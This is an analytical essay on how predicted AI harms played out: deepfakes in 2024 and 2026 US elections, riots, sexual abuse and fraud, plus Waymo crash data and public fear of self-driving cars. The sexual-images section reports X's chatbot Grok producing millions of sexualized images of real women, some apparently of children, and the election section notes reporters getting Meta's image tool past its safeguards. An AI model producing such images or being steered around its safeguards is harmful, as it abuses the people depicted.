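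This is a strong objection to any claim about how common AI fakes were. Simon and Altay cite a search by Brennen and colleagues as evidence that nobody used AI widely to deceive voters, though Brennen and colleagues thought they had seen only a fraction of what was there. The objection is weaker against the claim that no fake swung a national election, because a fake would have to reach a great many people to do that, and one of them would probably report it. It is stronger for local races, where a few hundred votes can decide the result, few journalists are watching, and a fake that circulated in private messages might never reach a database.

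### Campaigns take up the technique

Public attention to the threat was already declining. Simon and Altay found that the share of news stories mentioning AI, elections and threats together rose after 2022 but had fallen again by May 2025. About six months later, Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, began counting ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported 33 such ads and $19.7 million in spending on them as of late May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported 220 ads and over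 $137 million through October 11. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited a final estimate of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024.

That multiple is not very meaningful, because the group had detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in 2024, a base so small that a few missed ads would change the ratio enormously. The count also depends partly on AI disclaimers and, like the AI incident databases, on news coverage. The researchers call their numbers an undercount.

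The spending figures are also a poor measure of deception. They cover the cost of showing an ad even if AI played only a small part in making it, and in some ads AI only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* puts total spending on political advertising at almost $3 billion by August 9, so spending on the AI ads identified by early September was less than 3 percent of that total.

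Republican candidates and groups ran 81 percent of the ads in the October count and accounted for 88 percent of the spending. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, attributes this to the party's friendlier view of AI. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said they used the ads because they were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary ones. So AI apparently lowered the cost of a professional attack ad in 2026, though it had made little difference to the cost of a crude fake in 2024.

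The best-known examples targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released a realistic video of him standing in front of a Texas flag and reciting social media posts he had written years before. A conservative nonprofit group ran several AI ads about him. Talarico's opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, then released one in which a synthetic Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue about God and gender. Talarico responded that Paxton's campaign was "lying about a candidate in this race" and that he had tried to ban such deepfakes as a legislator.

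In October, Axios covered these ads under the headline *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026), which implied that what people had feared was happening. But the ads look rather different from the original prediction.

| Part | The fear since 2018 | The US in 2024 | The US in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Foreign agents or anonymous forgers | An American consultant, in the best-known case | Candidates, parties and allied groups, acting openly |
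| Mechanism | Voters believe a realistic fake released just before the vote | Mostly satire and images for people who already agreed | Paid attack ads, many of them released months before the vote |
| Victim | A candidate and the electorate | Candidates of both parties | Mostly Democratic candidates |
| Scale | Enough votes to change the result | No detectable effect on the result | At least $187 million in spending, with no demonstrated effect on votes |
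| Timing | The next election | Six years after the first warnings | Eight years after the first warnings |

Predictions about who would make deepfakes failed most clearly. People expected a culprit who needed to hide, so they thought about how to detect fakes and trace their origin. Paxton posted his ad himself, so nobody needed to trace it.

### Did the ads change votes?

Paxton lost. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), a report for NPR, describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. It also cites Republican strategists who said, after their party's heavy losses, that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

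Election results and strategists' opinions are weak evidence for the first half of that headline. Talarico might have won by more without the ads. Republicans also lost races up and down the ballot, and a bad year for the party would have hidden any small benefit from its advertising. The strategists knew who won, but not how the same voters would have behaved without the ads.

The headline is probably still right, given the older experiments that Simon and Altay reviewed. If ordinary ads have an average effect near zero in general elections, there's no obvious reason why synthetic ones should do much better, and they could do worse. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, suggested in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) that Paxton would have been better off presenting Talarico's quotations without AI, given how many voters dislike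 it. Researchers could test this by showing one random group of voters the deepfake and another the same words as plain text, then comparing how each group said it would vote.

It would also help to separate deception about whether footage is real from deception about what someone said. Some political operatives told Axios in April that most voters could now tell real footage from fake, but a viewer who knows a video is synthetic may still believe the words are accurate. Paxton's ad combined real remarks by Talarico, removing some context and changing some wording. Anyone who took it for a faithful summary was misinformed, even if they knew the video was fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, adds that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave people with a negative feeling even when they know it never happened.

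Other researchers worry more that once everybody knows fakes exist, politicians can dismiss real recordings as AI. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he considers it a bigger danger than people falling for fakes. Politicians tried this kind of denial several times in 2024. Trump falsely said that a photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Robinson lost badly, so the excuse doesn't always work. How often it does work is harder to say, because a successful denial would leave people unsure whether the evidence was real.

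### Laws written for anonymous forgers

Texas and California passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019. The Texas law made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. It covered only videos made with intent to deceive. By the end of 2024, sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections, according to Tuquero's December 2024 article. Many of these laws required a disclaimer on synthetic media published close to an election.

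These rules fit a last-minute forgery well but the ads of 2026 less well, partly because of timing. Paxton's ad was out by early September, about two months before the election, so its release fell outside the original 30-day window in Texas. A law with that window would apply only if the campaign kept distributing the ad into October.

The legal definitions cause more trouble because they leave it unclear whether some AI ads are covered. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, most state laws cover only ads that show a candidate doing or saying something they did not do or say, and many also require an intent to cause harm. Talarico had written the posts that his deepfake recited but had never said them on camera, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether such a law applies. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, promoted himself with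 unlabeled AI videos, which California law may well allow because he wasn't trying to injure or deceive anyone. The laws are often looser on satire too. When Democrats in New York asked election officials to investigate a Republican's unlabeled AI ad, he replied that it was satire.

Even a label may achieve little. The party's video of Talarico carried the words "AI-generated", but The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes them as easy to miss. Viewers can also learn from a label only whether the footage is real, not whether the candidate holds the views in the ad, which was the main point in dispute in this case.

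More than 70 percent of the ads in Wesleyan's October count had no AI disclaimer. Those ads did not necessarily break the law, because there is no federal requirement to include one. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclaimers to the patchwork of state rules. Enforcement should now be easier in one respect, because regulators know who paid for the ads, but known sponsors also have lawyers and a claim to free speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down on free speech grounds a California law against deceptive election deepfakes.

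U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), a bill senators introduced in July, has a similar problem. It would clarify that an existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting campaign authority also covers AI content. That would help against impersonation of a rival's campaign, as in the New Hampshire robocall, but much less against an ad whose sponsor openly attacks a rival. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that Democrats had a broader disclosure requirement in mind for the next Congress.

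### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

People who issued the warnings can argue that 2024 was quiet because of the warnings. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue, told Tuquero that public attention, detection efforts and outright bans had all mattered. OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its tools, and OpenAI and Meta both said their systems had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. The US intelligence center that monitors foreign influence also listed restrictions on AI tools among the obstacles to foreign operations.

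This reply is worth taking seriously, because a warning that works will always look exaggerated afterward. But refusing a request doesn't necessarily prevent harm. Many of those users probably wanted a joke, and anyone determined to deceive could use downloadable models without such restrictions. Reporters at PolitiFact, where Tuquero works, also got Meta's tool to produce images that fitted the story about Haitians eating pets, despite its safeguards. And prevention can't explain much about 2018 or 2020, when few laws existed and the technology was too difficult for most people to use.

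Comparing states could help isolate the effect of the laws. If the laws deterred deceptive fakes, states that adopted them should have seen fewer fakes, relative to the amount of political advertising, than similar states that didn't. But Wesleyan finds some of its ads by searching for disclaimers, so a state that requires disclaimers could appear to have more AI ads only because those ads are easier to find.

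The 2026 election offers a rougher test of the other safeguards. By then, Meta and X had dropped professional fact-checking, and the tools for making deepfakes were much better. If precautions had prevented many anonymous forgeries in 2024, more should have appeared in 2026. Instead, the fakes that attracted the most coverage were campaign ads, which is some evidence against the idea that prevention had made the difference. But Wesleyan tracks paid advertising, and forgers don't usually buy airtime, so its data could miss their fakes. Repeating Kapoor and Narayanan's exercise for 2026, with the same sources and definition of deceptive intent, would test more directly whether anonymous fakes had become more common too.

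## Deepfakes in riots, sexual abuse and fraud

People who worried about deepfakes in 2018 also expected them to cause violence. The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) warned in *Deep Fakes* that fakes could deepen social divisions as well as distort elections. In the usual scenario, one convincing video, perhaps of a police shooting or an insult to a religion, brings an angry crowd onto the streets before anyone can check it.

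This expectation was reasonable. In India that year, mobs killed more than 20 people after rumors about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. One video shared with the rumors came from a Pakistani child-safety campaign, but someone had cut off the explanatory ending. If an edited safety video could contribute to murders, a fake made to incite violence might do worse.

A deepfake caused a riot only if it appeared beforehand and the riot would have been unlikely, or much smaller, without it. The table shows whether five episodes meet these conditions.

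| Episode | Was there an AI fake? | Did it come before the violence? | Did it cause the violence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon, 2018–19 | Probably not | The disputed video did | Suspicion of the video may have contributed |
| London, November 2023 | Yes, an audio clip | Yes | Unproven |
| Southport, England, July 2024 | Yes, but a false name in plain text mattered more | Yes | Probably not |
| Ujjain, India, September 2026 | Yes, according to police | Unclear | Unproven, and unlikely to be the only cause |
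| France, October 2026 | Yes, many | The known fakes of the riots came afterward | No evidence that they did |

### Gabon, London and Southport

The best-known early case of political violence linked to a deepfake probably involved no deepfake. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. When he gave a New Year's address by video on December 31, he moved so stiffly that a political rival and many others called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers tried to seize power and failed. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* reports that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be fake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery. The soldiers said on state radio that the address had reinforced doubts about his ability to govern, which is a complaint more about his health than about forgery.

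An incident in London came closer to the scenario people feared. In November 2023, a fake audio clip appeared to record the mayor, Sadiq Khan, dismissing that weekend's ceremonies for Britain's war dead and saying that a pro-Palestinian march mattered more. The clip spread just before both events, and on the day of the march far-right counter-protesters fought police near the national war memorial. Khan later told the BBC that the clip had almost caused "serious disorder".

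The timing fits, but the counter-protesters had other reasons to be there. Far-right activists had already urged supporters to come to London, and the home secretary had spent the week publicly criticizing the march and the police. Nobody has shown how many of those who fought had heard the clip. It may have made some people angrier, but the counter-protest would almost certainly have happened anyway.

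The riots after the Southport killings started without synthetic video. On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class. Within hours, social media users were sharing a false name for him and a false story that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, though he was born in Cardiff. The next evening, rioters attacked police outside a mosque in Southport, and riots followed across England.

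An AI image of knife-waving men in Muslim dress outside Parliament circulated before the first riot, but it was obvious propaganda and made no claim about who the killer was. The false claim about his identity was a few words of text, which anyone could have typed in 2004. Even the false name can't fully explain the riots, because on August 1 a judge allowed the press to publish the killer's real name, and some of the worst riots came in the following days.

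### Ujjain, September 2026

The clashes in Ujjain, a city in central India, seem at first to be the best match for the 2018 fear. In *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes*, published on an entertainment website, Kumar (2026) blamed a fake AI video for "the entire clash". The video supposedly showed workers demolishing a whole mosque, when the city only wanted to remove a small part of it to widen a road.

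Police statements support a weaker version of this. According to the newspaper Dainik Jagran (2026), police said that some posts falsely claimed the whole mosque was coming down, and that AI-made images and videos had played a role in the unrest, but investigators were still examining what that role was.

The dispute also began before any known fake. The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026) reports that a court had approved the partial demolition 19 days earlier and that protests began on Saturday, September 26. Overnight into Monday, mosque leaders reportedly agreed to remove the section themselves, and the protesters went home. Young men began throwing stones at about 9:30 that morning.

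Nai Dunia's Hindi report *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (roughly, "Unrest spread by rumors in Ujjain", 2026) gives the most detailed police account. On Sunday one man used Instagram to call people to a nearby square. On Monday morning another posted a video of himself saying that police had arrived with an earthmover and urging everyone to come quickly. Police said that two other accounts had posted fabricated AI videos. They said that fake posts had appeared before the crowd advanced, but did not say when the AI videos were posted.

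An ordinary video of a man telling people to hurry could have drawn the crowd by itself. Mehta (2026), in *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive*, quotes a senior officer who accused five influencers of spreading misinformation and didn't mention AI. The police, who had just used tear gas on the crowd, also had an interest in blaming influencers, which is easier than defending a demolition that many residents opposed. AI fakes may well have made the clashes worse, but nothing published by the end of September shows that the fakes started them.

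### France, October 2026

The fakes that fact-checkers found in France depicted riots already under way. Protests about education and living costs turned into widespread rioting on October 17. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) describes pictures of an old couple whom rioters had supposedly robbed and stripped. One post had more than 3 million views by October 19, but the Paris prosecutor's office had no information to support the story. Lee and Summers' *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* examines an AI video that showed migrants hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower. The video passed six million views on X.

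They also found real footage with false captions. A video said to show looters in France was filmed at a Nike store in Los Angeles in 2023, and one said to show street vendors selling looted goods was filmed in Madrid. Both misled people in the same way as the AI-generated videos.

Other AI videos of protests were circulating before October 17. On September 24, Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reported many of them on TikTok, which experts thought were meant to increase polarization. Months of such videos may make people more willing to riot, but the French protests were about schools and prices, not the far-right causes in the videos. Such a gradual effect would also differ from the danger people had in mind in 2018, since no single fake would be responsible.

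The fakes did have a political use after the riots. President Trump claimed without evidence that Muslim migrants were responsible, and pictures of migrant mobs fit that claim. The more likely harm was therefore that people would misunderstand who had rioted and why.

### The liar's dividend

*Deep Fakes* introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage of being able to dismiss a real recording as fake. This advantage grows as the public becomes more aware of deepfakes, so warning people about them can increase it.

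Someone can benefit from the liar's dividend only if the recording is real, they call it fake, and enough people doubt it. The Gabon case nearly fits, but Bongo's opponents, rather than Bongo himself, benefited from casting doubt on a video that was probably genuine.

On October 21, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders, including Trump, of exploiting the riots. "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France," he said. ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) notes that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

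Macron's remark doesn't qualify as a liar's dividend on the evidence so far. He was right that such images existed, as *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (Lead Stories, 2026) had identified one two days earlier, and he didn't call any real recording fake. But because he named no images, his supporters could apply the remark to any clip they disliked, including genuine ones of people stoning police cars. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this criticism and suggests a fair standard for officials, who should name the clip, explain how they checked it and correct themselves if they were wrong.

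In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether false denials work. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched real political scandals, and some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. This raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but mostly failed among those who had seen it on video. The experiments predate the realistic AI video of 2025 and 2026, and people who have since seen a few dozen convincing fakes may be much more willing to doubt a real video.

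### Sexual images

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces added by AI. Sexual abuse was therefore the technology's first known use and, for years, by far its most common. Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier, and 96 percent of them were pornographic. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, all the pornographic videos showed women.

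The 96 percent figure became one of the most repeated statistics about deepfakes, often with no mention of its limits. Deeptrace sold software for detecting deepfakes, so it gained from public alarm. All of its sources were on the English-speaking internet. The figure also covers only videos, which if anything hid part of the problem, because it leaves out still images such as those made with DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creators soon withdrew it, but Fortune (2019) reported that other people kept repackaging and distributing it.

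At first most known victims were celebrities. By 2023 the tools were cheap and simple enough for schoolchildren to use on each other. That September, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had used an app to make nude images of them from ordinary photographs. A similar case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, became public within weeks.

Surveys since then suggest that such cases are not isolated. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, 15 percent of high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school from the previous school year. Hundreds of students can hear about one image, so this figure doesn't measure how many were victims. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, reported in 2025 that about 6 percent of American teenagers said someone had made such an image of them. In February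 2026 UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said this had happened to them in the past year.

Those numbers are probably too low, because children may be unwilling to tell an interviewer about an image and can't report one they don't know about. The best international survey of adults is a 2024 study by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues. Of the more than 16,000 people they questioned in ten countries, 2.2 percent said they had been victims of synthetic sexual images.

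The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when users of X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. They asked in public replies, often under the woman's own post, and Grok posted the results there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in that time, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

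The group didn't know what users had asked for, so it couldn't say how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Its definition also included people in swimwear and underwear. Even if only one image in ten was abusive, one product would have generated 300,000 abusive images in 11 days. Several governments opened investigations or blocked Grok, and in mid-January X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

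### Fraud

Voice cloning has made an old phone scam more convincing. A criminal takes a short recording of someone's voice, often from social media, and uses software to generate new speech in that voice. He then calls the person's parents, says there has been an accident or an arrest, and asks for money at once. The urgency matters as much as the voice, because it discourages the parents from hanging up and calling their child back.

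Companies were among the first known victims. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the head of a British energy company had paid about $243,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video meeting in which his colleagues, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes.

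Official statistics took much longer to include AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has published total losses for many years, but it first added a separate figure for AI in its report on 2025. More than 22,000 complaints that year mentioned AI, with losses of about $900 million, or roughly 4 percent of the almost $21 billion in reported internet crime losses.

That figure could be too high or too low. Victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic, and many never report the fraud, but some people who fell for a human impersonator may blame AI because it is less embarrassing. The category also includes fake investment sites and messages written by chatbots, so losses to cloned voices and faces alone must be smaller. Nobody can yet use the figure to measure growth, because there is no earlier one to compare it to.

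The most quoted estimate is a 2024 forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the total for all internet crime reported to the FBI that year, so writers who treat the $40 billion as the coming cost of deepfakes are counting a great deal of fraud that needs no AI.

### Which deepfakes made the news

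The first reporters to write about deepfakes, at Vice in December 2017, correctly identified who was being harmed, because their story was about the pornographic videos on Reddit. Attention then moved to politics. Silicon Republic's *96pc of deepfakes online are pornographic in nature* noted in 2019 that coverage of the dangers had focused on democracy and cyberattacks.

Even Deeptrace, the company behind the 96 percent figure, encouraged this. Its chief executive, Giorgio Patrini, said that cases in Gabon and Malaysia showed how deepfakes were "already destabilizing political processes" (Rappler, 2019), although digital experts had not found enough evidence that either video was fake.

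The distortion ratio, a danger's share of coverage divided by its share of recorded harm, roughly measures the mismatch. In Deeptrace's count, 96 percent of the videos were pornographic, so at most 4 percent were political. If 40 percent of articles about deepfakes in 2019 were about politics, which is only an assumption, the ratio for political deepfakes would be at least 10. Counting videos is a crude way to measure harm, because one fake of a president could matter more than a thousand others. But no political fake known by then had done damage on that scale, while the women in the pornographic videos had already been harmed.

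Sexual deepfakes and deepfake fraud reached a mass audience about five years after political ones. All three had famous cases within about two weeks in early 2024. A robocall cloned President Biden's voice, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X, and Hong Kong police described the fraud against Arup. The five-year lag is approximate because it is based on landmark stories rather than article counts.

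Virginia and California passed laws against sexual deepfakes in 2019, the same year as the first election deepfake laws. But Congress didn't make it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes until 2025, when it passed the Take It Down Act. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

The public was broadly right that deepfakes would become realistic, cheap and available to almost anyone. People were mostly wrong about the victims, who were far more often women, girls and people with savings than candidates or governments. These groups overlap, because female politicians are frequent targets of sexual deepfakes. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found such material depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. People who expected deepfakes to be used against politicians were right in those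 cases, but they were probably thinking of forged speeches.

AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) warns against treating deepfakes only as disinformation. Precautions chosen for disinformation can work poorly against other harms. People who feared political fakes wanted detection tools and labels. These can help against fraud, which fails if the victim realizes the voice is fake. They do much less for a girl whose classmates are passing around a nude image of her, because the classmates usually know it's fake already.

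## Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are easier to study than deepfakes, because nobody has a full count of deepfakes or of the people they harm. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has regularly asked Americans since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and since 2021 federal regulators have required companies to report crashes. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, also publishes how far its cars travel, so anyone can work out how often they crash.

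People use "self-driving" for two different technologies, and the crash record covers only one of them. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the software does all the driving under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere, do not exist yet, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund.

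| | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Driverless operation (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Tesla's Autopilot | Waymo's robotaxis |
| Who has to watch the road | The person behind the wheel | The software |
| Where people meet it | In cars they can buy | In taxis in certain cities |
| A typical failure | The driver trusts the system too much and stops paying attention | The software misjudges an unusual situation |

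### What AAA found

Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that three out of four drivers in AAA's first survey said they felt "afraid" to ride in a self-driving car. The table shows most of the later surveys, including the 2021 to 2024 results that Teslarati published.

| Published | Afraid to ride | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 75% | |
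| March 2017 | 78% | +3 |
| January 2018 | 63% | −15 |
| May 2018 | 73% | +10 |
| March 2019 | 71% | −2 |
| 2021 | 54% | −17 |
| 2022 | 55% | +1 |
| 2023 | 68% | +13 |
| 2024 | 66% | −2 |
| 2025 | 61% | −5 |

On March 18, 2018, between the third and fourth waves, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. The software was driving, but Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to step in, and federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone. The best-known death involving a self-driving car was therefore partly a failure of human supervision, which is the typical danger of driver assistance.

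Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that the share of drivers who were afraid rose from 63 to 73 percent after the accident. AAA usually surveys around 1,000 people, so a ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. A year after the accident, 71 percent were still afraid.

But the case for a large Tempe effect depends on one low reading. Fear had been at 75 and 78 percent before it dropped to 63, and Korosec (2018), in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars*, wrote that January that it was beginning to wane. If the 63 percent reading was unusually low by chance, the accident did little more than return fear to its earlier level. Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in California and its driver died, so the May figure reflects both accidents.

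Only 54 percent were afraid in 2021, but this may not mean that the effect had worn off. AAA's recent results count unsure people separately, and they made up about 30 percent of the total in 2022. If respondents in the early waves had less chance to say they were unsure, some of them probably said "afraid" instead. *Americans Becoming More Leery of Autonomous Technologies* (Bellon, 2020) also reported an AAA study that found Americans becoming less comfortable with driverless transport, at a time when the main series seems to show fear falling sharply. Fear fairly clearly stayed high for a year after Tempe, but when it fell is much less certain.

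The description of the car also varied. Reports on the first waves refer to a "self-driving car", while reports from 2018 use "fully self-driving vehicle". AAA Oregon/Idaho's account of the 2025 wave starts by describing a vehicle with no pedals or steering wheel, although most of Waymo's cars have both.

The largest rise in the series came in 2023, though no accident as famous as the one in Tempe had come just before it. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said AAA had not expected such a dramatic decline in trust, but pointed to high-profile crashes in which people had relied too heavily on the technology already in their cars, which was driver assistance. ChatGPT's release a few weeks before the survey may also have made people warier of AI in general, though answers to Pew's question about concern had barely changed by December 2022.

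On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

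An accident that helped to end a company barely changed the results of AAA's poll. In the next wave, 66 percent of respondents were afraid of self-driving cars and 25 percent were uncertain, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. The remaining 9 percent would trust the car, the same share as a year earlier. Trust was already so low that few people were left who could lose it. In 2025 trust recovered to 13 percent and fear fell from 66 to 61 percent. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives that wave's margin of error as 4.4 points, so the fall in fear could be chance.

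### Crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and had crashed far less often per mile than human drivers do in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

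Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The newest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found significantly lower rates for all three outcomes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell most, by 96 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent, meaning that any reduction in that range is reasonably compatible with the number of crashes, allowing for chance. An earlier paper, described in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction has stayed at about 80 percent since then, while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

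The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. It also includes injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, using a federal estimate that these make up 32 percent of the total. This adjustment is open to dispute, but without it the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

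Waymo employees wrote most of these papers, so the IIHS study of July 2026 is valuable as an outside check. Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 per million miles, so the comparison works out like this:

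Waymo's rate = 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

reduction = 1 − (1.28 ÷ 4.06) = 0.68, or 68 percent

Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, compared with the 64 that IIHS counted for Waymo. If chance is the only source of error, a count of 64 is compatible with a long-run average of 49 to 82, a reduction of 60 to 76 percent. This range doesn't account for mistakes in judging which crashes a person would have reported. But IIHS would have had to miss about 139 crashes, more than twice as many as it counted, for Waymo's rate to match the human rate.

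### Objections to the record

IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because companies must report crashes but not how far they drive. No other company volunteers the figure, so the evidence is about Waymo and is little help in judging whether Zoox or Tesla could match it. IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, which The Drive considers the study's real lesson.

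Waymo's benchmark covers human drivers in the same places, so the choice of cities and roads matters less than critics sometimes suggest, but it limits what anyone can conclude about other places. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The cities in the comparison also get hardly any snow, and Waymo leaves its limited freeway driving out of the comparison. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

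The IIHS study's results also varied by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. But on Waymo's measure of injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, 90 percent. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35 percent figure may come from inconsistent counting of police-reportable crashes. If the police in San Francisco record few minor collisions, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

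Nobody can yet compare death rates with much confidence. Americans have a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. One death more or less would change the comparison a lot. The 95 percent reduction in serious injuries is also based on small numbers, about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, and Waymo leaves a crash out of that category if it can't get the police report in time. But even three times as many crashes would be 84 percent below the benchmark.

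Streetsblog USA mainly objects that human drivers are too low a standard, since some of them are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is a fair objection to calling the cars safe enough, but replacing an average driver with a Waymo would still prevent crashes. Insurance data suggest that Waymo would also meet a somewhat higher standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study in which Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features.

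### Has the safety record changed minds?

The clearest evidence comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Every year it shows about 2,000 people, recruited by probability sampling, a video about the levels of automation and then asks how much they would trust each level "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening". *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) shows that over that period, trust in Level 2 rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 and comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell. Over the same years, the best-documented Level 4 operator built up a strong safety record.

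The foundation also followed 316 drivers over about five years. Of those who first preferred Level 4, 57 percent moved to a lower level, and nearly half of those who first wanted no automation moved to a higher one. People who give an extreme answer once often give a more moderate one the next time, so these shifts are weaker evidence of disillusionment than the yearly trend.

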